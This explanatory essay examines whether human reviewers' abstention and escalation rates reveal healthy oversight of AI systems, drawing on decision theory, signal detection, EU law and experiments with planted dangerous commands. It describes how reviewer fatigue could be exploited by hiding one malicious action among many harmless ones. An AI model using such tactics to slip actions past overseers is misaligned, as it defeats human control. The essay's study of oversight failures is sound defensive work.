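# Human abstention as a signal of healthy AI oversight

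## Abstention, escalation and requests for evidence in human oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor what an AI system produces or proposes and step in when something looks wrong. Hospitals rely on it for diagnostic software, public authorities for systems that assess risk, and companies for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as sending messages or moving money. In many of these arrangements, a reviewer must check the output or proposed action and give an answer before anything happens.

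Suppose an AI agent in a company's accounts department proposes to pay a €48,000 invoice into a bank account that the supplier has never used before. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends fresh human approval for actions including payments, deletions and changes to permissions. The clerk who receives the request can approve it, reject it or hold back. One way to hold back is to escalate the case to someone with more authority, time or expertise, such as the finance director. Another is to ask for more evidence, in which case she keeps the case and the payment waits while she calls the supplier to check the account number. She can also decline to decide, for example because the supplier is her brother-in-law or because the file does not contain enough information, and the payment then waits until someone else takes it up.

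A reviewer decides a case by approving or rejecting it, and abstains by escalating it, asking for evidence or declining to decide. The abstention rate is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer abstains. If a clerk calls a supplier, learns that the account is genuine and then approves, the case still counts as an abstention because she asked for evidence before deciding.

An override is also a decision, in which the reviewer rejects the system's recommendation or replaces it with her own. An interruption is different because someone halts a system that is already running, whether or not it has requested human input. Much of the available evidence counts overrides and interruptions, and some writers group all forms of intervention together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law,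 lists correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case and escalating a decision as forms of intervention. This grouping makes sense for designing a review process, but it makes statistics harder to interpret, since an intervention rate of 10 per cent could come from reviewers who are sure the system is wrong or from reviewers who cannot tell.

Researchers also use "abstention" to describe AI systems refusing tasks and asking for help. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, separates the system's verdict on a case from the decision to call in a human. A verdict of "indeterminate" may be correct, in which case nobody needs to review it. The researchers expected that a rule sending every indeterminate verdict to a person would waste reviewers' time, but it did not on their benchmark. Across 496 policies, that rule sent an average of 48.9 per cent of cases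 to review, compared with 53.0 per cent for the rule they preferred. Despite these similar volumes, the rate of indeterminate verdicts and the rate of escalation measure different things. How often a system asks for help depends on the system and its settings, and that rate can stay the same even if the people who receive the requests stop reading them.

### The proposal and its rival readings

When most requests are sound, a reviewer who reads every request and one who has stopped reading both approve nearly everything, so their records look almost the same. The same problem can arise with rejections. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example from recruitment. A tool scores applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates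 and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Although the manager clicks on every rejection, the ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated decisions.

Counting abstentions might reveal inattention that approvals alone don't show, because abstaining takes some engagement with the case. A clerk reviewing an AI agent's payments can approve €48,000 without opening the invoice, but she can hardly ask about a new bank account without having noticed it. If she used to query one payment in thirty and now queries none, while the agent and its workload have stayed the same, she may have stopped paying attention. The organisation would learn this from records it already keeps, before a fraudulent payment went through.

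Existing frameworks come close to treating abstention as a signal of healthy oversight. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that organisations track approvals per hour, time spent on each request, escalation rate, override rate and the share of deliberately inserted errors that reviewers find. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO similarly wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. Routine agreement alone was not enough for a reviewer to be flagged.

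There are good reasons to expect attention to decay. Automation bias is the human tendency to rely too heavily on the output of an automated system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, and the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes how the bias works: a recommendation frames the choice, and people then disregard contrary information or never go looking for it. It affects experts. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. (That is a share of the errors, and leaves open how many errors there were.)

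Reviewers who answer many similar requests tend to scrutinize them less, a decline called approval fatigue. *Authorization Architectures* treats the right number of prompts as an unsolved research problem, because people approve mechanically when there are too many, and a prompt may come after an irreversible step when there are too few. Over time, reviewers may also lose skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" because automation leaves people least prepared for the rare and difficult events in which they are most needed.

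A low abstention rate may mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention, or that the system is reliable and seldom gives them reason to abstain. An external audit of VioGén, an algorithm that Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS, which reports the figure, accepts that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool but asks whether the officers were really judging for themselves. The agreement rate alone is not enough to judge the quality of oversight, which would be excellent if the officers departed from the tool in exactly the cases where it was wrong, but absent if they did so at random. The audit measured agreement rather than abstention, but abstention rates are ambiguous in the same way.

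A low rate can also come from reviewers who see the problem and keep quiet. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, and client advisers had formal authority to change its results. According to the EDPS, the advisers had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when to use that authority, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

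High rates of abstention or escalation are no easier to interpret than low ones. Reviewers may be careful, they may have noticed that the system has got worse, or they may be confused about their job. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly lacked the training to interpret the scores of a tool that predicts severe partner violence, and were unsure how to use them. Some followed the tool uncritically, but a person in that position could as easily pass every case to a superior. Reviewers may also escalate to avoid blame. The EDPS warns organisations against making the overseer a scapegoat when an automated system fails, and a clerk who expects blame for a bad payment but none for a late one has good reason to send every payment to the finance director. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly argues that a high correction rate is not necessarily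 a sign of desirable oversight, and that organisations should read it together with qualitative reviews of individual cases.

### What healthy oversight has to mean

Choosing between these readings requires a definition of healthy oversight that does not depend on the abstention rate. Current definitions are based on outcomes. The EDPS defines effective oversight as human involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on results, above all by preventing or mitigating harm. Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harms from the system.

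In a review queue, the catch rate is the share of bad cases that a reviewer stops or holds back, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that a reviewer stops or holds back. Oversight can be considered healthy if the catch rate is high enough for the harm at stake while the false alarms, delay and hours of work remain tolerable. The definition has to include these burdens because a clerk who held back every invoice would catch every fraud, but no supplier would be paid.

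Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of demand that oversight can place on reviewers. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person has to recognise inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. In synergy, the most demanding level, people have to intervene on wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, so that person and system together do better than either would alone. At that level, abstaining on a correct output counts against the reviewer, because the aim includes reducing the risks that human intervention introduces.

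The same framework treats monitoring as a signal detection task. Reviewers collect cues, such as an unfamiliar account number or a low confidence score, until they have enough evidence to act. Their decisions depend on how well the cues separate bad cases from good ones and on their threshold, which is how likely a case must seem to be bad before they stop approving it. An abstention rate can therefore rise because reviewers have become better at spotting fraud or merely because they have become more nervous.

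Catch rates are hard to observe in ordinary work, since nobody knows how many of the approved cases were bad. An organisation can estimate them by planting known bad cases among the real ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends this, and also suggests establishing the right answers for historical cases with ample time and resources, then comparing them with what reviewers catch under their normal load. That is laborious, whereas measuring an abstention rate only requires counting log entries. The abstention rate is a surrogate measure, an easily counted quantity used in place of one that is hard to observe, and its usefulness depends on how closely it follows the catch rate.

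Outcomes alone would not tell an organisation what to repair. For that, researchers have turned to the conditions under which a reviewer can succeed at all. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, explain four that Sarah Sterz and colleagues had identified:

- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the system and of what an intervention would do. The clerk needs to know which account the supplier normally uses.
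- Causal power is the ability to change the result, so her rejection must actually stop the payment.
- Self-control means that she governs her own actions. Fatigue can undermine it, and so can a threat from another person.
- Fitting intentions are the motivation to do the job properly, which poor working conditions may wear away.

Gaube and colleagues add questions about whether an intervention is feasible, including how much effort it takes, how urgent the case is and the consequences of a delay. A reviewer with ten seconds for each case may have full authority to ask for evidence but no realistic chance to do so.

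Methods for measuring oversight are less developed than these lists. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for applications of language models and found that writers refer to human oversight without stating who reviews, what evidence they use and what authority they have to overrule. They also found no shared metrics for accountability. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues propose evaluating how well people detect and override erroneous outputs, whether they follow the oversight protocol, and how the arrangement performs in the long run.

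*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes one of the more concrete attempts to measure oversight, pairing each condition for effective review with an indicator. It measures time by comparing the median review time with the window for the decision, and competence by the share of planted faults that reviewers catch unaided. For vigilance, it proposes tracking the catch rate over time and comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. This comparison makes the override rate less ambiguous, since overriding 1 per cent of cases is unremarkable if the system errs in 1 per cent but alarming if it errs in 10 per cent. Even if the two rates matched exactly, reviewers might still have overridden the wrong cases.

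### What the AI Act and the EDPS ask for

European law has adopted much of this vocabulary. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes recruitment tools and some medical devices. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and stop it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes from this that a human's presence is not enough without the ability to override.

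Article 14 does not explicitly mention escalation or requests for evidence. Its closest provision to abstention is the power not to use the system in a particular situation. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the user acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers (the organisations that use a system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Neither article requires anyone to calculate how often reviewers abstain.

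*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes the Act's clause on automation bias. It finds that the Act focuses on developers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also questions how a court or regulator would enforce a duty to enable awareness of the bias.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date Chaturvedi and colleagues still give, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a few days earlier and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The amending text on EUR-Lex does not change the wording of Article 14, but it allows the Commission to limit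 the article's requirement for some products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* observes that, until late 2027, contracts will mostly determine whether a human fallback is real.

The quality of review already matters in UK data protection law, because a decision without "meaningful human involvement" counts as solely automated. The ICO's audit guidance, *Human review*, therefore tells organisations to log every override with the reasons and to give reviewers a manageable caseload. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful.

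The EDPS paper concentrates on what makes oversight work and offers no legal interpretation. Its four conditions, again adapted from Sterz and colleagues, are a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override and fitting intentions. Most of its advice concerns the employer. Reviewers need enough time, training that includes examples of the system failing, and confidence that overriding will not harm them. The paper recommends outside audits of how far reviewers depend on the system, and suggests having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's. For critical decisions, a second person can check the first reviewer's work, preferably without knowing the first reviewer's answer where independence matters most.

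The paper gives reasons for caution about explanations as a remedy. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, simple, readable explanations for incorrect recommendations were associated with less accurate choices. The paper gives equal reason for caution about formal authority. Robodebt, an Australian scheme, matched tax and welfare records between 2016 and 2019 to recover supposed overpayments. Staff had the power to overturn the automated debt notices, but management's targets rewarded the number issued, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

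## What an abstention rate can and cannot reveal in theory

When a clerk abstains, the payment goes out late, the finance director loses ten minutes and the supplier may complain. An organisation needs to know when abstaining is the right choice before it can judge whether a clerk does it too often or too rarely.

### When holding back is the right choice

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the standard rule for when to abstain. The paper is about pattern recognition systems, which sort inputs into classes, and uses "reject" to mean declining to classify an input. In a review queue, that corresponds to abstaining, since rejecting a payment is a decision.

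The rule compares expected costs. Suppose a clerk believes that a payment has probability p of being bad. Call the cost of a wrong approval c_m, the cost of a wrong rejection c_r and the cost of abstaining c_a, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Approving then costs p × c_m on average, rejecting costs (1 − p) × c_r, and abstaining costs c_a whatever the truth turns out to be. She keeps her expected cost lowest if she follows three instructions:

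- approve if p is below c_a/c_m;
- reject if p is above 1 − c_a/c_r;
- hold back if p lies in between.

Chow gave both kinds of error the same penalty, which makes the range symmetrical. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, so the system should answer only when it is more than 80 per cent sure. In most review queues, the two errors carry different penalties. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) sets out the version with unequal penalties used here.

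Suppose a wrong approval costs 100 units, a wrong rejection 10 and an abstention 2. The clerk should then abstain whenever p is between 0.02 and 0.8. If the finance director becomes busier and an abstention costs 4 units, the range shrinks to between 0.04 and 0.6. Hu also gives the condition for the range to exist at all, which is that c_a must be below c_m × c_r/(c_m + c_r), or about 9.1 in this example. That is the expected cost of deciding in the worst case, when p is 1/11 and approving and rejecting are equally bad.

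How far the abstention rate moves depends on how many payments have probabilities near the edges of the range. Suppose a clerk reviews 1,000 payments and puts 900 at a probability of 0.005, 60 at 0.03, 30 at 0.3 and 10 at 0.7. When escalation costs 2, she holds back the last three groups, 100 payments in all. When it costs 4, she approves the 60, rejects the 10 and holds back only the 30, so her abstention rate drops from 10 per cent to 3 per cent although she has read every file with the same care. If her probabilities are right, about 22 of the 1,000 payments are bad, and the number she stops or holds back falls only from about 18 to 16. A manager looking only at the abstention rate would probably suspect that she had become less careful.

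Chow also proved that, under the optimal rule, the error rate can be calculated from the "reject function", the abstention rate at every possible threshold. This seems to favour the abstention rate as a measure. For example, if a reviewer stops deciding cases with a 4 to 5 per cent chance of error, and her abstention rate rises from 3 to 5 per cent, the extra 2 per cent of cases would have produced errors in roughly 0.09 per cent of all cases. Adding up the errors from every such slice of cases below her threshold gives the errors that remain. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's result and notes that each further increase in abstention removes fewer errors than the last.

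This calculation needs the abstention rate at every threshold, but an ordinary log records it only at the one the reviewer used. The calculation also assumes that her probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of classifiers for satellite and aerial images, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. A tired clerk who gives every payment a probability of 0.005 and approves them all is applying the rule correctly to inaccurate probabilities.

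### What a request for evidence is worth

Chow's rule assigns abstention a fixed penalty, c_a, and treats the case as resolved. This describes escalation reasonably well if the director always gets the answer right. If she doesn't, c_a has to include the expected loss from her errors. The rule fits a request for evidence less well, because the clerk still has to decide once the evidence arrives, and the evidence may mislead her.

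Decision theorists handle this case with the value of information, an idea that dates back to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966). *The Last Expectation* (Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub, 2026) defines it as the expected reduction in decision cost from having the information before deciding. It equals the expected cost of the best decision available now, minus the average expected cost of the best decision after each possible result, weighted by the probability of that result. Looking is worthwhile if this difference exceeds the cost of looking.

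Suppose a payment has a 5 per cent chance of being bad, and a phone call to the supplier gives the right answer nine times in ten, whether the payment is good or bad. Without the call, the clerk should approve the payment, at an expected cost of 5 units. Over 1,000 such payments, 50 are bad. If she calls about all of them and follows the answers, she wrongly approves 5 bad payments (500 units) and wrongly rejects 95 good ones (950 units), an average of 1.45 units per payment. The call is therefore worth 3.55 units per payment, so she should make it if it costs 2 units but not if it costs 4.

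The same call is worth nothing for a payment with a 0.5 per cent chance of being bad. A worrying answer would raise that chance only to about 4 per cent, and with these costs the clerk should still prefer approving the payment to rejecting it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI agents that act on stored information, states the general principle that a check has value only if its result can change the decision, however much uncertainty it removes. In this example the call can change the decision only if p lies between about 1 and 47 per cent. If the call costs 2 units, it is worth making only between about 3 and 37 per cent, whereas an infallible escalation at the same cost is worth making between 2 and 80 per cent. An organisation that tells its clerks to ring suppliers instead of asking the director should expect fewer abstentions,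 even if the clerks are as careful as before.

Doctors face the same choice. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the "test-treatment" threshold, she should treat without testing. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* shows how both follow from the accuracy of the test and the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* applies them to HIV-positive patients in Uganda. If tuberculosis is likely enough beforehand, its probability stays above the treatment threshold even after a negative result, so the doctor has no reason to order the test. A low number of tests alone therefore doesn't show whether a doctor is following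 this logic or being careless.

Higher stakes can make requests for evidence more common or rarer. Wang and colleagues give the example of a delivery address stored sixty days ago. An agent can reasonably use it unchecked to send printed documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. They prove that, if the check is imperfect but its burden is small enough, the best choice moves from proceeding to checking, and then to refusing without a check, as the harm from a mistake grows. The last step happens because the check can itself be wrong. For the payment with a 5 per cent chance of being bad, a reassuring phone call still leaves a 0.6 per cent chance. Once a wrong approval does more than about 1,710 units of harm, with a wrong rejection still at 10, the clerk should reject the payment without calling.

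*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people ask questions in roughly this way. In the first experiment, 125 participants imagined situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. When the list was long, participants asked a clarifying question more often if they did not know what the customer preferred. When it was short, this uncertainty made no credible difference to how often they asked, and they tended to recite the whole list. In the second experiment, 120 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask before carrying out an instruction. Ambiguity raised the rating by about 20 points, and a more serious potential mistake (breaking down the wrong door rather than opening the wrong cabinet) raised it by between 4 and 5. Having three possible meanings instead of two did not raise it further.

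People ask more when they are unsure and when errors have serious consequences, which gives some support for treating abstention as a sign of thought. But the participants were imagining everyday scenes, and none had been reviewing requests all day. If reviewers behave similarly, their abstention rate will depend mostly on whether they noticed any doubt and much less on how serious it was.

### One number and three unknowns

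Even a reviewer with sensible thresholds produces a rate that is hard to interpret, because it mixes her skill with the quality of the cases. If she holds back every case that she does not approve, then:

abstention rate = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

If she also rejects some cases outright, the right-hand side gives her abstentions and rejections combined, and both are in the log. The organisation needs three numbers but observes only one, with or without rejections.

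Suppose two reviewers, Ruth and Dan, each check 1,000 cases, of which 20 are bad. Ruth holds back 14 bad cases and 36 good ones. Dan holds back 1 bad case and 49 good ones. Both have an abstention rate of 5 per cent, but Dan has held back 5 per cent of both the bad cases and the good ones, which is what he would achieve on average by picking cases at random.

If the developers improve the AI system so that only 2 cases in 1,000 are bad, and neither reviewer changes, Ruth's abstention rate falls to about 3.8 per cent and Dan's stays at 5 per cent. A manager who treated a high rate as a sign of diligence would now prefer Dan. As the last row of the table shows, Ruth's rate would fall by the same amount if the system had not improved and she had begun to miss most of the bad cases.

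| | Bad cases held back | Good cases held back | Abstention rate | Catch rate | Bad cases approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 14 of 20 | 36 of 980 | 5.0% | 70% | 6 |
| Dan | 1 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 5.0% | 5% | 19 |
| Ruth, better AI system (average) | 1.4 of 2 | 36.7 of 998 | 3.8% | 70% | 0.6 |
| Ruth, less attentive | 2 of 20 | 36 of 980 | 3.8% | 10% | 18 |

The equation shows why the abstention rate responds so weakly to the catch rate. If the false-alarm rate stays fixed, a collapse of the catch rate from 100 per cent to zero lowers the abstention rate by no more than the base rate, which is 2 percentage points when 2 per cent of cases are bad and 0.2 points when 0.2 per cent are. Chance can easily hide changes of this size. At around 50 abstentions per 1,000 cases, two batches can easily differ by ten even if nothing has changed, and Ruth's collapse in the last row produces a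 difference of twelve.

The abstention rate, counted together with rejections, sets a ceiling on the catch rate. If reviewers hold back or reject 1 per cent of cases and 2 per cent are bad, they cannot have caught more than half of the bad ones. If they hold back and reject nothing, they have caught nothing. This is the best theoretical case for watching the rate, and it supports the worry about a clerk who used to query one payment in thirty and now queries none. But the ceiling helps only when the combined rate is below the base rate, the share of cases that are bad. If reviewers hold back or reject 5 per cent of cases and 2 per cent are bad, they could have caught all of the bad ones or none. Using the ceiling also requires an estimate of the base rate, which takes planted cases or second reviews.

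### Better eyes or a lower threshold

In signal detection theory, sensitivity is a reviewer's ability to tell bad cases from good ones, and response bias is her readiness to report an error. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using the theory to study how people detect unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones.

In the usual model, each case arouses some degree of suspicion, which follows one bell curve for good cases and another for bad ones. Bad cases arouse more suspicion on average, but the curves overlap, and the reviewer holds back every case above some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. It is calculated by converting the catch rate and the false-alarm rate into positions on a normal curve and subtracting the second from the first. Ruth, with a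 catch rate of 70 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 3.7 per cent, has a d′ of about 2.3, while Dan's is zero.

If a scandal in another department makes Ruth more nervous, she may move her cut-off until she catches 17 of the 20 bad cases. With her sensitivity unchanged, under the model she also holds back about 99 good cases instead of 36, and her abstention rate rises from 5 to 11.6 per cent. This is an improvement only if catching three more bad cases is worth 63 more false alarms, which depends on how much harm the fraud does. Training might instead teach her to recognise harmless oddities, so that she still catches 14 bad cases but holds back only 10 good ones. Her oversight would clearly be better, and her abstention rate would fall to 2.4 per cent.

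*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives formulas in which the best cut-off depends on how common bad cases are and on the harms and benefits of each outcome, so the cut-off should change when these do. Ruth can keep the same probability threshold, say 2 per cent, but when fraud becomes ten times rarer, she needs about ten times stronger evidence for a payment to exceed it. If she adjusts properly after the AI system improves, her abstention rate should be below the 3.8 per cent in the table.

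How cases are presented can also shift the cut-off. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined language models acting as overseers of other systems' recommendations. It reports that a long, rigorous-looking account of how a system reached its answer shifted the overseer towards rejection rather than lowering its sensitivity, with more false alarms on correct work, because a detailed account contains more claims that the overseer tries and fails to confirm. Human reviewers may react differently, but a company that saw abstentions rise after redesigning its review screen could not assume that its reviewers had become better at finding errors.

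### Whether reviewers hold back the right cases

Ruth and Dan differ in which cases they hold back. Researchers have a standard way to measure this for classifiers that may decline to answer, which El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named the risk-coverage trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier decides, and risk is the error rate among them. Ruth and Dan both have a coverage of 95 per cent, but only 0.6 per cent of the 950 cases Ruth approved are bad, compared with 2 per cent of Dan's, the same share as if nobody had reviewed them.

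A risk-coverage curve extends this comparison to every possible level of caution. An evaluator ranks the cases from least to most doubtful, then calculates what the error rate would have been if the reviewer had decided only the least doubtful half, the least doubtful 60 per cent and so on. The error rate falls as she decides fewer cases if her doubts track real errors, and stays flat if they are arbitrary. Drawing the curve for a human reviewer requires a rating of doubt for each case and the correct answers, but a log of approvals and escalations contains neither.

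The relationship between abstention rate and accuracy varies widely in practice. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) ranked AI models' answers by the models' own confidence. When the researchers kept only the most confident 30 per cent of each model's answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 92.7 to 98.7 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed flat. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 85.3 to 55.1 per cent, and to 11.3 per cent among its most confident tenth. All three models would have had the same abstention rate at each step. Human doubts may be distributed differently, but these results show how little the abstention rate constrains the accuracy of the remaining answers.

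Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a classifier falls short of a perfect ordering, in which it would decide every correct case before any incorrect one. If 98 per cent of cases are good and coverage is 95 per cent, a perfect reviewer would approve no bad cases. Ruth falls 0.6 percentage points short of that and Dan falls 2 points short. Part of this gap may be irreducible, because the file doesn't contain enough information to tell good cases from bad. Another part is ranking error, where the classifier accepts the wrong cases at a given coverage. Rabanser and Papernot found that rescaling confidence scores does little to reduce ranking error, since it rarely changes the order of the cases. A memo urging Dan to be more careful would probably do little for his ranking either. He might hold back 100 cases instead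 of 50, but on average he would catch only 2 bad ones instead of 1.

Researchers often summarise the whole curve by the area beneath it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that this gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. They prefer to measure "silent" failures, meaning errors that the system accepts, as a share of all cases processed, averaged over the possible thresholds. Their measure changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets. At a single threshold, Ruth lets through 6 silent failures per 1,000 cases and Dan lets through 19. This count is closer to the harm an organisation wants to prevent than any figure about abstention.

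In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) review ways to test whether a person's confidence tracks their accuracy from one trial to the next. They warn that response biases distort simple correlations between confidence and accuracy, and discuss alternative measures based on signal detection theory. An organisation that asked its reviewers to rate their doubt would have the same problem.

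### When more escalation makes review worse

So far, we have assumed that Ruth's catch rate does not depend on how many cases she receives. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) drops that assumption. In its simulation, a software guard scores the risk of each action a coding agent proposes, then either lets it run or escalates it to a human. The 125 actions include many difficult ones, such as installing an unfamiliar package or running a disguised command to delete files. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions dangerous, meaning they needed approval or should be blocked.

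The simulated human is perfectly reliable up to a set capacity. Each review beyond that lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches that minimum by the 65th review. The safest policy escalates enough actions to stop the guard from approving too many dangerous ones itself, but not so many that the reviewer becomes unreliable. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64 per cent of actions to the human, and 42 per cent of dangerous actions got through, compared with 57 per cent when the guard sent everything.

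The best share of actions to escalate changed with the reviewer's stamina. At a capacity of 50 it was 72 per cent, and 22 per cent of dangerous actions got through, compared with 39 per cent under full escalation. At a capacity of 10 it was again 64 per cent, but more than half of the dangerous actions got through. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's limited stamina by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. Under a policy that escalated 88 per cent of routine actions, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40 per cent chance of success. Under a policy that escalated 26 per cent, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100.

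These figures come from a model of fatigue that Turan assumed and did not measure. Turan says that the advantage of partial escalation follows from that assumption, and that the simulation is a reason to study real people. Experiments would be needed to show whether reviewers get worse over a session, and how fast. The labels are also one person's judgement. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the "pragmatic" one called 87 of the 125 actions safe and the "cautious" one 45. The base rate of dangerous actions, the simplest term in the equation, is 30 per cent by the pragmatic reviewer's labels and 64 per cent by the cautious reviewer's, so even that term is open to dispute in a queue like this.

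In Turan's model, software escalates cases to a human, whereas a clerk who abstains passes them to another human. The reasoning carries over if the person receiving the cases tires in a similar way. A finance director who receives five queries a day can investigate each one, but at fifty she may start approving them without checking. The clerks' abstention rate would then be high, but their caution would protect nobody. In Chow's terms, c_a would rise with every case already in her queue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and level of risk. When requests exceed it, the organisation should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

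## Experiments with planted errors and with the option not to answer

Turan's simulation assumed that people review less reliably as requests pile up. Experimenters can check this by planting an error and counting how many reviewers stop it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports a large test of this kind in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for the user's permission before it runs a command.

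### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, because only the displayed text had changed.

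The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic offers an automated classifier in place of these prompts, and it blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce such a decline, but it can't explain why the early catch rate was so low. Turan's simulated reviewer catches every dangerous command at first and 20 per cent when exhausted, so the real testers did worse early in a session than the simulated reviewer did when exhausted. From the first prompt, some testers may have been approving commands without reading them, while others may have read them and not seen the danger.

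The size of the decline is uncertain too. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved. It wrongly allowed 116, and testers stopped 6 of those, or about 5 per cent. Blocking every command that either one stopped would have raised the catch rate from the classifier's 89.0 per cent to 89.6 per cent.

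The most important missing figure for the abstention rate is how often testers refused harmless commands (the false-alarm rate). If one prompt in a 50-prompt session were dangerous and testers kept refusing harmless commands as often as before, a fall in the catch rate from 17 to 5 per cent would remove about one refusal per 400 prompts, and nobody reading the log would notice. If tired testers also stopped refusing harmless commands, the drop would be much clearer in the log. The false-alarm rate would also help to show whether testers had become worse at recognising danger or merely readier to approve.

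The testers worked on code that was not theirs, in an environment built for the study, so they would have lost nothing if a command had deleted a database. People protecting their own work might read more carefully. Users of the real product approve 97 per cent of prompts, but most of those prompts are probably safe. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, because it sells the product that includes the classifier. Testers who were unsure had no senior engineer to consult. Anthropic recorded only whether they approved the command, so the results don't distinguish testers who were sure it was dangerous from those who merely had doubts.

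### Confidence in faulty code

A smaller experiment recorded what reviewers believed and did when they missed an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to write six short functions with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, visibly faulty code for another, and code with a silent defect for the third. The visibly faulty code failed automated checks and a comment exposed the problem, while the code with the silent defect passed the checks. The instructions had explained that the checks covered only basic functionality.

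One task was to add up a member's charges, some of which had been refunded or cancelled. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would show a balance other than zero.

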